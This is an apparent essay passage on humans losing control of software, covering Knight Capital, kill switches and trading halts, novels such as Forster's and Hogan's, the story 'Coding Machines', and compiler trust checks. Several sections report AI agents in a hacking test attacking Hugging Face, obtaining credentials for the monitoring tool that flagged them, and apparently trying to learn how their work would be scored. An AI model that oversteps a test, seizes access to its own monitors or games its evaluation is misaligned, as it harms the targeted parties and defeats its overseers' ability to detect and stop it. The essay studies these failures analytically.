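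Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge how obvious they were, we would need to know how many similar alerts were false alarms. If a security team received 1,000 alerts in a month and three mattered, a report that described only those three would make the team look careless. OpenAI also found that its review system for released products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, but it doesn't say how many harmless actions the system would have flagged.

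I don't think hindsight excuses the decision of 27 June, though. The staff had already traced the alert to agents that were taking a hacking test and using an improvised message board. Stopping a test for a few days is far less disruptive than stopping a service that millions of people use.

The physician Richard Cook, who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argued in his essay *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious failures need several faults at once, so it is a mistake to look back and single out one as the root cause. As the SEC says, a simple double-check could have prevented Knight's losses, but so could deleting Power Peg in 2003, testing it in 2005 or choosing a new flag in 2012.

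A company that fixes only the last fault may leave others in place. In October 2011, Knight Capital mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It added safeguards against that mistake but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

### Halting a system before anyone understands it

Exchanges use trading halts to regain control without first having to explain what went wrong. In May 2010, the exchange's computers could pause trading for five seconds without identifying who was selling or why. The pause gave buyers time to return. This is good evidence that a halt can work, but not proof, because prices might have recovered anyway.

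After the crash, US regulators introduced halts for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly. The results have been mixed. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and investors struggled to price funds that held halted shares. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, US exchanges halted the whole market for 15 minutes on four days. On three of those days, prices ended lower than they had been at the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because a halt only gives investors time to think, and they had real bad news to respond to.

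A single firm can also use a kill switch, which cuts off its own orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies in one of its groups, but none for the router. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cut-off at that limit might have acted almost immediately. It might also have stopped legitimate trading on other days, which is one reason firms hesitate to install such switches.

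The SEC had already tried to require such controls with a rule, adopted in November 2010, that made brokers limit the risks of their market access. Knight's own review concluded that the firm complied. In 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as the first case under the rule. It is hard to say how many similar disasters kill switches have prevented since then, because a switch that works may leave a loss too small for anyone to investigate.

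Stopping a program also requires knowing where all its copies are running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every workload using the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. Stopping a program does not undo its earlier actions either, so a firm that disconnects its trading program still owns whatever the program has bought.

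The controls must also be out of the program's reach. In the hours between the alert of 19 July and OpenAI's first attempts to stop the tests, the agents obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's report doesn't say that they used these credentials to interfere with the tool. If they had switched it off a day earlier, OpenAI might have continued to investigate the attack as a customer of the targeted company, unaware that its own agents were responsible.

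## Novels about machines that nobody understands any more

Novelists imagined people losing control of their machines well before software existed. Five works published between 1909 and 2001 each describe a different way this could happen, and several of these ways resemble real failures.

### A repair system that needs repair

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a future in which people live alone in small rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Its long-dead designers left full instructions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. The better a man knows his own duties, Forster writes, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole Machine. People lost this understanding without planning to, and none of them will admit that the Machine is out of control.

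Specialisation needn't be dangerous if specialists can fill the gaps in each other's knowledge. In Forster's society they can't combine what they know. When a woman called Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts complaints only through the Mending committee. When she asks whether anyone else has complained, the Mending committee refuses to tell her, so each defect looks like one person's problem. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face also each held half of the evidence, but they compared what they had.

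In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people eventually stop complaining about the Machine's defects. Vashti comes to hear the sighs in her music as part of the melody, and others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where engineers saw damage to the seals of the space shuttle's boosters on several flights and gradually came to accept it, until a seal failed and destroyed the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Anyone who judged the Machine by the number of complaints would have thought it was getting better, and a software company can make the same mistake when fewer of its code changes are reverted.

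In Forster's story, beds then fail to appear all over the world, and nobody can get used to not sleeping. People suspect a saboteur. The committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and a famous lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently for it to recover. By the time the air is foul, the authorities are asking the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works.

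One company in the SNAFUcatchers report had a fault in the tool it used for all its repairs, and treated the fault as worse than an outage. Forster's audience applauds when told that its own repair system is faulty. That difference in attitude probably matters more than how much either group understood, because the company's engineers didn't fully understand their system either.

The Machine also changes without human direction. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, notes that it can repair itself and even evolve new functions. But Forster never explains why it eventually fails, according to the review Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops*. Lost understanding may have caused the breakdown or only prevented anyone from fixing it. The second reading fits the story better, since the Machine kept working long after the last person who understood it died.

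### A worm that its author can't describe

Forster's characters lose their understanding gradually, but the hero of John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) gives his up by choice. Nicky Haflinger evades an authoritarian American government by rewriting his identity in the continental computer network. He eventually releases a "tapeworm", a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In the passage that Shoch and Hupp quote at the start of their article, he says he no longer knows exactly what is in it, because it automatically adds pieces as it travels. If someone disables one segment, the worm fetches a spare copy from another part of the network.

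Ordinary worms in the novel are easier to kill than the last one. In a passage quoted in a 2019 message to the Unix history group TUHS, the hero reflects that killing a worm could take days, and sometimes weeks. A technician tells his superior that a worm like the last one is theoretically impossible, but that it exists and nobody can kill it without demolishing the network.

Brunner meant this as good news. The worm spreads information that the authorities had kept secret, so the people who lose control are those who had used it to spy on everyone else. He told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 (*Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*) that computers could liberate individuals or help governments dominate them. He even thought Robert Morris might have done the public a service with his worm, by reminding "our lords and masters" that a computerised society is fragile.

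This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats more oversight as better. Sterz and colleagues require overseers to have intentions that fit the role, and the government in Brunner's novel lacks them. But Haflinger's solution removes everyone's control, including his own. If a piece of code his worm had picked up began deleting hospital records, he couldn't stop it, and he might not even know it was there. Brunner avoids this problem by writing a worm that turns out well, but Morris released a real one and couldn't choose its outcome.

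Brunner also told the newspaper that computers are machines and "will stick with what they were told to do", much as Samuel had told Wiener. The remark is strange coming from Brunner, because he had invented a program whose fictional author couldn't say what was in it.

Real worms have usually been easier to remove than Haflinger's. Programmers at several universities took Morris's program apart and circulated repairs within days. Conficker was closer to the worm in the novel. According to the essay *the conquering worm*, it infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and researchers were still finding it on large numbers of machines years later. Any owner could clean an infected computer, but it was difficult to get millions of owners to do it. A worm can therefore be almost permanent even if specialists understand every line of it.

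### Testing whether the off switch works

James P. Hogan sold computer systems to scientists for the Digital Equipment Corporation before he became a novelist, as he recalls in Tangent Online's *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*. In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), his engineers run an experiment to find out whether they could still switch their system off, which neither Forster's committees nor Brunner's officials think of doing.

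In the novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, as FictionDB summarizes it, technology has become too complicated for people to handle by the middle of the 21st century, and the computer network that handles it for them is becoming overloaded too. Engineers have therefore given parts of the network the ability to teach themselves. A reader's post on Daily Kos, *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, describes what happens next. A survey crew on the Moon sends in its data and asks what equipment is available to reshape some ground. The network works out its own method and immediately carries it out, which does the job but nearly kills people.

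The fault is the one Wiener had warned about, a goal that leaves out something people care about. Raymond Dyer, who helped develop the upgrade, has no idea what else it might do. Removing the upgrade would be safe in one sense, but the network would then fall further behind in its work. Dyer proposes testing a more advanced system, Spartacus, on a nearly finished space station, far from anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. His team gives Spartacus an instinct for survival, a fleet of repair drones and a factory that can make parts. They then deliberately interfere with its work to see whether it turns hostile and whether they can still cut it off.

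Some companies do a modest version of this. Netflix wrote a tool called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are at their desks, to test whether the service can cope. A similar drill at Knight Capital, in which staff practised disconnecting the order router, would have revealed that they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

Dyer's experiment has a weakness, though. SFBook's review *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) sets out the reasoning behind the book: an intelligent machine will probably be self-aware, a self-aware machine will probably want to survive, and a machine that wants to survive may try to remove threats, including people. Because Dyer's team programmed in the survival instinct, the experiment can't confirm the first two steps. It can only show how people would fare in a fight over the off switch with a system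 that already had the instinct, which is still worth knowing.

A system that learns also learns from being tested. Spartacus doesn't know at first that people exist, and discovers them because something keeps disrupting its work. Every failed attempt to cut its power gives it practice at keeping the power on. With ordinary software, researchers can avoid this by starting each trial from a fresh copy, but they can't do that with an inhabited station that its drones have been rebuilding. As casualties mount, the experiment becomes the kind of emergency it was meant to prevent.

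The attack on Hugging Face also came out of a test, but METR traced it mainly to the agents' attempts to learn how their work would be scored. An agent can evidently do damage outside its test without a survival instinct, so engineers who watch only for signs of one could miss the danger.

### Programmers as archaeologists

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), by Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science, probably covers software maintenance in more depth than any other well-known novel. The heroes belong to the Qeng Ho, a people who trade between the stars thousands of years from now. Their ships run programs that go back to the 20th century. The Qeng Ho no longer understand all of their software because they have kept every program that still works, and there is now far more useful code than anyone can master.

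*Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (2014) reproduces a scene in which young Pham Nuwen explores this code. The traders' very complicated timekeeping system rests on a small program that counts seconds, apparently from the moment a human first stepped on the Moon. The count actually starts about 15 million seconds later, at the zero point of an early operating system. (Vinge means Unix, which counts from the start of 1970, so the true gap is nearer 14.2 million seconds.) The traders know what the program does and can rely on it completely, but the usual explanation for its start date is wrong. A programmer who believed that explanation might "correct" the start date and make every clock in the fleet wrong.

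Pham's teacher, Sura, doesn't try to understand it all. She thinks the best a programmer can do is learn how the layers fit together and how to search for a tool that may help. When her ship runs low on cooling fluid for the crew's hibernation chambers, she finds a temperature-control program that somebody wrote 500 years earlier after a war had caused a similar shortage. It is "almost precisely" what she needs. In *Programmer Archaeologist*, Ortiz Zuazaga quotes another line, according to which many archived programs are lies and all of them have bugs.

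A program that almost suits its new use can be very dangerous. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed faster, and one number became too large for its 16-bit slot, whose maximum was 32,767. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. Vinge writes that old programs used in the wrong setting cause the most common accidents in space, and Knight Capital's losses from Power Peg had the same kind of cause.

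Pham wants to rewrite everything. His colleagues reply that he and a thousand friends would need about a century just to reproduce the top levels of the fleet's code, and that the result would have its own inconsistencies. This contradicts Naur, who thought that starting again would probably cost no more than reviving a dead program. But Naur was thinking of a single program, while Pham wants to replace thousands that depend on one another.

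Groce, a computer scientist, traces the idea to Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which argued that no single technique then in sight would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. Groce says the plot requires Brooks to be right "with a vengeance", in a universe where every method of checking programs automatically has failed. He adds that some computer scientists have called the setting unrealistic, saying the silver bullet already exists.

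The translation of Bun is a better objection than any of them had at the time. By Sumner's estimate, AI made the translation about 33 times faster than a small team would have been. If agents sped up Pham's project by the same factor, it would take about three years instead of a century. The other half of his colleagues' reply is harder to answer. New code has to work with every program that relied on the old code. Bun's developers already had the tests to check this, but Groce gets the impression that the Qeng Ho have no formal proofs or even good documentation.

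Vinge also ruled out the help that Sumner had. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which he wrote first but set later, reveals that machines can't think as well as people in this part of the galaxy. The characters in the second book don't know this and keep hoping for machines that can. Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) argues that the gap between what they know and what the reader knows makes the story a tragedy. This limit on machines also means that the century of rewriting isn't a prediction about a world with coding agents. Without thinking machines, Pham is tempted by what Groce calls a "monstrous" substitute, a method of turning people into enslaved specialists who can concentrate only on their task.

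Much of the plot depends on trapdoors in an ancient network of sensors, which Pham knows about and his enemies don't. They believe they are watching everyone through the network, while he uses it against them. When most people lose their understanding of a system, the few who keep theirs can gain a lot of power over the rest. In a software project with a truck factor of one or two, the other developers have to trust those one or two people, partly because nobody else can check their work.

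### Programs left to evolve

Unlike Pham's programs, which stay as people left them, the programs in Peter Watts's *Maelstrom* (2001) breed. Watts, a marine biologist by training, reprints the key passage in a blog post, *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn* (Watts, 2024). Some programmers write filters to catch viruses, and others write viruses that can disguise themselves from the filters. Tired of endlessly rewriting their programs to fight each other, the programmers add genes and a little random variation and let natural selection adapt the programs instead. They end up with a network full of predators and parasites that change too quickly for anyone to follow. No one will disconnect the network, because civilisation can't run without it.

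Selection also produced Thompson's circuit and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, but people chose the tests, so the results did a job that somebody wanted. In *Maelstrom*, selection favours programs that survive and reproduce, whether or not they are useful to people. The novel is therefore a poor guide to experiments in which people still set the tests, but a better guide to what might happen if they stopped.

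In 2024, Watts admitted he was surprised, and even a bit disappointed, that his prediction hadn't come true. He thinks criminals are partly responsible, because they want programs that follow instructions, and a program that mostly reproduces won't steal many credit card numbers. Years earlier, in the comments on *Another Step Towards the Maelstrom*, he had compared the criminals' programs to ornamental goldfish, which breeders select for their own purposes. The same reasoning applies to companies, whose customers want coding agents to follow instructions. Watts did think somebody might let a program loose out of pure malice.

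He wrote the post because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had just reported that self-copying programs could arise from random bytes. In his novel, people had to give programs genes before evolution could begin, and he wrote that it had never occurred to him that code might start copying itself unaided. He was excited by the result but pointed out that other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the paper, that the evidence was partly anecdotal, and that he had no real expertise in computer science.

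Watts also mentions that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had speculated about digital life emerging from noise on the internet. The experiment gives this idea little support, because it ran all of its random strings as programs. Computers on the internet mostly store data and pass it on without running it, and modern operating systems are designed to prevent data from running as code. Programs that people have deliberately written to spread are far more likely to cause trouble.

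### What invented cases can teach

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, complained that people who hear about advanced AI immediately bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argued that these films set the starting point for people's guesses even though nobody thinks they are true, and that storytellers have to meet requirements that forecasters don't. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct wouldn't be much fun to watch, however likely the event was.

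Hogan's characters survive against nearly impossible odds. This makes the ending enjoyable to read, but engineers shouldn't plan on similar luck. A story also follows a single course of events, and the details that make it convincing make it less probable. For Brunner's ending to come true, someone must write a worm that spreads everywhere, the authorities must be unable to remove it, and it must release the right secrets without doing serious harm. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a one in eight chance.

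The five works are therefore not evidence of how often people lose control of software. Defenders of fiction reply that they can still serve as thought experiments. Philosophers also use invented cases to find out what follows from certain assumptions, and the cases needn't have happened for that to work. Forster's story raises the question of who will repair the repair system, which an engineer can answer for a real system. The question matters in practice, since AWS's engineers had to restore some internal tools before most of their recovery could proceed. The thought experiment fails if the author builds in the answer without saying so, as Brunner did by making his worm harmless to everyone who deserved sympathy.

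Fiction can also supply concepts, and Brunner's worm is the clearest example. *worm n*, an entry in a project that collects early uses of science-fiction words, says his novel was probably the first to use the word in this sense. Such a program already existed, though. *The conquering worm* describes Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote at the company BBN in 1971, four years before the novel. Creeper moved from one computer to another, deleting its previous copy as it went, and BBN produced a second program, Reaper, to remove it. The science-fiction news site File 770 credits another novelist, Gregory Benford, with inventing the computer virus.

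Brunner gave Shoch and Hupp a name and a vivid picture of one program running on many machines and replacing its lost parts. They had once used the film *The Blob* to describe a similar idea, a program that would expand to fill a building's computers overnight and shrink back in the morning, and a colleague preferred the term "vampire programs". They don't say whether the novel prompted them to include their emergency stop command, though the morning of the crashes reminded them of a scene from it.

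Morris knew the book too. His mother told reporters that it was one of the most tattered in his room. Brunner accepted only a small share of the blame. When people had suggested earlier that another of his novels inspired a kidnapping, he answered that "when it is steam engine time, somebody is bound to invent the steam engine". Creeper is some evidence that people would have invented worms without the book.

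A concept borrowed from a novel can also mislead people. The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* introduced the Xerox experiment by way of a Theodore Roszak novel in which computers bring society to a halt. The column then described the worm as if it were the novel's invented program, calling it aggressively invasive and saying that it destroyed whatever programs the other computers were running. In fact, the worm took over only idle computers.

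The alarming sense of "worm" is now the usual one. According to the *worm* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, people now assume that only malicious hackers write worms. Shoch continued to defend the original idea, and in an article copied to the funsec mailing list he called the worm a kind of distributed computation that was "really interesting and powerful". Companies now spread single computations over thousands of machines every day, though people rarely call these programs worms.

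## The short story "Coding Machines"

Lawrence Kesteloot's 2009 short story *Coding Machines* begins with a bug in a small office in Mountain View, California. Over about three weeks, three programmers discover that their tools contain code nobody can account for, which alters other programs and has spread to most of the devices around them. The narrator is the junior member of the team, and his colleagues Dave and Patrick designed the product they are building.

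### A bug that goes away by itself

Dave's program crashes because of a wrong number, and he can't find where the number comes from. The narrator suggests the compiler is at fault. Patrick replies that programmers should blame the compiler last, because new code is far more likely to contain a bug than a tool that thousands of people use. This is good advice, but if everybody follows it, a real compiler bug can last a long time.

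The narrator then shows Dave the machine instructions that the compiler produced for the faulty line. There are far too many, including some that Dave has never seen a compiler use. Dave rewrites the code slightly, the strange instructions disappear, and he goes back to work. By Friday they have returned, although nobody has changed the file.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, warns against Dave's kind of repair. If tampering with a compiler goes wrong, the result may look like a mysterious defect, and programmers who "code around" the defect leave its cause in place.

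### Clean source, strange binary

The narrator downloads the compiler's source code and searches it for the strange instructions. Most of them aren't there, but the compiler's binary contains hundreds. He builds a new compiler from the official source, and the new binary contains them too. Dave realises that the old compiler, which built the new one, must have inserted them.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the general point in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading a program's source code isn't enough to establish what the compiled program does. The machine may therefore run something different from what a code reviewer approved, even if the reviewer checked every line.

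The narrator writes a small tool that searches every program on his computer for the instructions. Its list of infected programs fills three pages and includes the software that runs Java, Python and Perl, any of which the team might have used to write a replacement compiler.

Patrick and Dave ask about the problem online, where some forums ignore them and most mock them. The readers have some reason for doubt, since most people who blame their compiler are wrong. Dave also presents the question as a joke, begging for an explanation so that his colleague won't make him write a compiler in assembly language (a readable form of machine instructions). The team offers no test that a sceptical reader could repeat.

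They end up writing that compiler in two weeks, then use it to rebuild the official one. The narrator's tool finds nothing strange in the result.

### The old network switch

They admit only then that they never found out what the code was for. They run Wireshark, a program that displays a computer's network traffic, and see nothing unusual, but the narrator then finds Wireshark on his list of infected programs.

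As a check, they watch the lights on a network switch, the box that connects their computers. The lights flicker whenever Wireshark reports traffic, so the narrator concludes that Wireshark must be reporting all of it. Patrick isn't satisfied, so he borrows an oscilloscope from the hardware engineers upstairs and connects it to the cable. The oscilloscope shows long bursts of signals while the switch's lights stay dark. He then fetches a switch from years earlier, and its lights flicker in time with the oscilloscope.

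The narrator was right to compare two instruments, but he wrongly assumed that they were independent. A program and a switch that hide the same traffic count as one source, like two newspapers that print the same agency report. The old switch is useful because the infection hasn't reached it. An instrument that keeps reporting normal conditions when something is wrong is more dangerous than one that fails visibly, as some monitoring tools did when they went down with the servers in the Apache breakdown. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings to the operators of an Iranian uranium plant while it damaged their centrifuges.

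The oscilloscope restores only part of the team's oversight. They can see that there is hidden traffic and could stop it by unplugging the cable, but they don't know what the traffic contains, so they can't judge how much harm it does.

### Who wrote the code?

A handwritten letter then arrives from a team in Virginia that has seen the posts. Four years earlier, this team had found its own programs altered, and rebuilding them from source removed the changes for only a few hours. Later attacks struck a team in San Diego, where the source code had changed too, and one in Spain, where the changes were in the compiler's source. Each team found a workaround, but it no longer worked by the next attack. The Virginia team predicts that the code will next move deeper, perhaps into the processor.

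If this is right, every successful repair also shows an adversary which defence to overcome next. Defenders can reduce the risk by hiding some checks from the adversary, as AIDE² hides an evaluation from the agent it tests.

The letter argues that only machines could be responsible. Its first reason is that the instructions look like the product of trial and error. In one place, four obscure instructions only test whether a number is positive, negative or zero. Patrick had already said the code felt "cold", as if someone had tried every combination until one worked.

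But a person can write a program that searches for code. In 1987, the computer scientist Alexia Massalin published one that tested short sequences of instructions to find those that gave the right answers. Her best-known result finds the sign of a number in four instructions. Like the strange code in the story, it subtracts a register from itself together with the carry bit, and Kesteloot may well have had it in mind. The story's instructions are good evidence that a machine searched for them, but not that a machine made the decision to search.

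The letter's other reason is that the attackers are technically brilliant but "socially naive". Anyone who understood programmers would expect them to rebuild their software, so a human attacker would have skipped the early versions. The writers notice that each version caused trouble for only one team in the world. They conclude that the machines were using these teams to find their own weaknesses, because the machines couldn't predict what people would do.

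Real attackers often start with simple methods because they work. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a 2015 case in which attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, and malicious code ended up in more than 4,000 apps. The pattern of victims is also weak evidence, because if the code accidentally broke one program in a million, a few teams would have problems and everyone else would notice nothing.

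The narrator recognizes much of this. He admits that his team has no evidence of machine authorship, "only the lack of another explanation", and considers that virus writers might have generated the instructions with a program. He then rejects this explanation because he thinks no human would write a worm this way. Massalin's program is a good reason to think the explanation was right. The guests on CoRecursive's *Coding Machines*, a podcast adaptation of the story, also found human authors more plausible, and one of them thought of the National Security Agency on hearing "Virginia".

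The attack on Hugging Face has since made it harder to rule out machines that act without instructions. But investigators of that attack had records and matching credentials, and the letter contains no comparable evidence.

### Checking one compiler against another

Wheeler answered Thompson with a test he calls diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short 1998 post. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and proved in his dissertation that it works if certain assumptions hold.

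Suppose a team has a compiler's source code and a binary, A, that was supposedly built from that source by an earlier copy of the same compiler. To check A:

1. The team compiles the source with a different compiler, T. This produces a new binary, B. B's instructions differ from A's because T translates code in its own way, but B should do the same job.
2. The team uses B to compile the same source again, which produces C.
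3. The team compares C with A. If A is faithful to its source, the two should be identical, bit for bit.

A mismatch means either that A contains something its source doesn't explain or that one of the test's conditions has failed, such as the requirement that the compiler always produce the same output from the same input. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt T as well, and the defenders can choose T after the attack. T can be slow, lack most features, and even be malicious in ways that don't affect the test. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he knew was corrupt, which the test caught.

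Kesteloot's programmers do almost all of this without realising it. They use their homemade compiler as T to build the official compiler, then build the official compiler again with the result. If they had compared this last binary with the one they originally downloaded, they could have published a mismatch for others to reproduce. Instead, they scan it only for the strange instructions they already know about, so they would miss any new ones.

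Passing Wheeler's test shows that a compiler's binary matches its source code. The source itself could still be harmful, so somebody has to read it, and that person can miss something, especially in a compiler as tangled as the one that overwhelms the narrator.

### What reproducible builds add

Wheeler's test requires builds that come out the same every time, and these have become much more common since 2009. The tools for the Go programming language, including its compiler, have been reproducible since August 2023, after their developers removed ten causes of variation. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,672 builds of these tools, and all matched.

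GNU's *Reproducible Builds* points out that it can take real work to show that a difference between two binaries is harmless, so exact matches avoid a lot of argument. When builds are reproducible, several organisations can agree on the correct result and treat any other as suspect.

Reproducible builds alone wouldn't have exposed the code in the story, though, because everybody's infected compiler would have produced the same infected binary. The people checking have to use different tools. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a trustworthy base for building other software, recreated its binary exactly on three versions of Linux. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that all three used some version of GCC, so the result adds only limited confidence. The developers later obtained the same binary with a different compiler, tcc.

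Patrick's plan to start from something very small also has real counterparts. Wheeler's page describes projects that try to build a whole system with as few ready-made binaries as possible. One of them, builder-hex0, is a minimal system for building compilers without trusting an existing one.

The letter's prediction about the processor is harder to answer. In a 2009 mailing-list exchange about the dissertation, Gadi Evron objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can cover many of those components, so the same test can apply to them. He accepts that hardware is more difficult because chips are harder to compare than files. Chip designers may also be legally barred from knowing everything a chip is supposed to contain. X-ray methods that can map a chip without damaging it may eventually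 help.

### Which parts are believable

The tampered compiler is the most plausible of the story's technical premises. In 2009, the year Kesteloot published the story, researchers found a virus, Win32.Induc, that altered installations of the Delphi compiler so that they infected the programs they compiled. A monitoring program on an infected computer could also realistically give false reports.

The modern switch is much less believable. Switches come from many manufacturers and use different chips, so code written for an office computer normally wouldn't run on them. Many simple switches also have little software to infect. The podcast version is more believable because it replaces the switch with the light on the computer's own network socket, which an infected computer might be able to control.

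It is even harder to believe that the code could spread through the world's devices for nine months without anybody else noticing. The narrator finds it with a short script. Compiler developers and virus researchers examine machine instructions for a living, and network companies measure traffic with many kinds of equipment, some of it old. If a million programmers used the compiler and each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing each month, about ten would notice a month, or 90 in nine months. Ridicule might silence one team, but probably not 90 programmers who could confirm one another's findings.

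Kesteloot also leaves some things unexplained. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same source, so it isn't clear why Dave's bug disappears and then returns to an unchanged file. The letter also doesn't explain how the machines find out what each team did to get around them. The hidden traffic might carry that information, but nobody in the story reads it. Finally, the code can make both Wireshark and a switch conceal its messages, yet it doesn't try to hide its instructions from the narrator's script.

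### Spreading without a purpose

Patrick says that viruses spread because they're good at spreading, not because they have a purpose. He is right that copying needs no purpose, since the self-copying programs that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues obtained from random bytes had none. Selection could even make such code harder to find, because people delete the copies they notice.

But Patrick's idea doesn't fit well with the letter. Machines that pick one team, watch how it responds and repair their own weaknesses are pursuing a goal. Code without a purpose might produce a similar history if many variants existed and only the best-hidden survived, but it wouldn't be running experiments on programmers. The narrator accepts both explanations without noticing the conflict.

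He also takes comfort that the code doesn't seem malicious. He compares it to mitochondria, parts of our cells that probably descend from free-living bacteria, and decides to leave it alone because fighting it might produce a hostile strain. The worry has some basis, since incomplete treatment can favour resistant bacteria. But code can do harm without malice or purpose, as the crashed Altos at Xerox showed. The narrator also has little basis for calling this code harmless, since he has worked out only a few fragments of it and has never looked inside the hidden messages.

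Leaving the code alone is also risky, because if the letter is right, it will keep moving deeper and become harder to remove. The narrator imagines telling the government or a chip manufacturer and being laughed at, as his colleagues were online, and he goes home without telling anyone. But when his colleagues posted, they had only a description of some odd instructions. He now has an oscilloscope trace and an old switch, and anyone with similar equipment could repeat the test in an afternoon.

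## Essays and scenarios that warn of lost control

Kesteloot's narrator decides not to warn anyone, but many programmers, lawyers and AI researchers have published warnings about real software. Some of these warnings are now old enough to check against what happened.

### One number in Colorado

For six hours on the night of 10 April 2014, nobody in Washington State could reach emergency services by calling 911. Somers (2017), in *The Coming Software Apocalypse*, traces the failure to a server in Colorado that gave each call its own number. Its programmers had set an upper limit in the millions, and when the count passed it, the server rejected new calls. They hadn't foreseen this, so they had set no alarm. Finding the cause took until morning, and fixing it required changing one number.

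Somers bases his argument on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies software safety. Engineers could once test every state a machine could get into. A device with 10 switches has 1,024 possible settings, few enough to try one by one, but a device with 50 has more than a thousand trillion. Software has far more states, and people keep adding to it because it is easy to change. A commentary in UnHerd pointed out that engineers can see when a physical machine has become too elaborate, but nobody sees this in code. Leveson also thinks that serious failures usually come from wrong requirements, not coding mistakes; the 911 server, for example, did what its programmers had told it to.

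Even experts with full access can struggle to say what a program might do. After Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, NASA specialists studied the code for nearly 10 months. They found no evidence that it was to blame, but couldn't prove that it wasn't. Another team then spent 18 months on it and reported more than 10 million ways the car's computer could cause this acceleration. That team was working for one side in a lawsuit over a crash, and its finding doesn't establish that the software caused the crash.

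Somers predicted that software failures could get worse unless people became better at making software. Single faults now reach further than they did in 2014. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, as at Xerox. This doesn't mean that software has become less reliable, because Somers gave no failure rate to compare with today's, and a fault can do more damage when more people depend on the same supplier.

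One remedy Somers described is model-based design, in which engineers draw the rules a system must follow, such as that a lift may move only when its door is closed, and a program generates the code from the drawing. Nearly all the safety-critical code on the Airbus A380 came from such a tool. Eric Bantégnie, whose company made it, told Somers that programmers know how to code but have trouble deciding what to code, because requirements in ordinary language are ambiguous. Coding agents have since taken over much of the coding, which Bantégnie thought people did well. People still have to decide what to code, and they mostly give the agents requests in ordinary language, with the ambiguity he described.

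### Using answers without explanations

Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and it was sold for decades before anyone explained how it worked, in 1995. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls this kind of gap intellectual debt. In Zittrain (2019), *Intellectual Debt*, he argues that people take on more of it whenever they accept a machine-learning system's answers without looking for the theory behind them.

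Intellectual debt differs from cognitive debt because there may be nobody who can explain the system. A former colleague might understand billing code that a team doesn't, but nobody can fully explain some of the answers a trained model gives. Zittrain illustrates technical debt with a routine update at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 that left millions of customers unable to use their accounts properly. Intellectual debt differs from this too, because engineers could in principle have untangled the bank's systems.

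Zittrain worries first that people can't predict how a system will behave in unusual situations if they don't know how it works. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with near-total confidence. People could not have predicted this error from the classifier's good record on ordinary photographs.

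He also expects trouble when systems that nobody has explained begin to act on one another's output. Even very simple programs can interact badly. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers were automatically setting prices for the same used book. One charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059 percent of the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds, which is about the price of the cheaper copy when a biologist noticed it. Each rule makes sense by itself, and anyone who saw both could have predicted the result, but seeing two trained models might not be enough to predict how they would interact.

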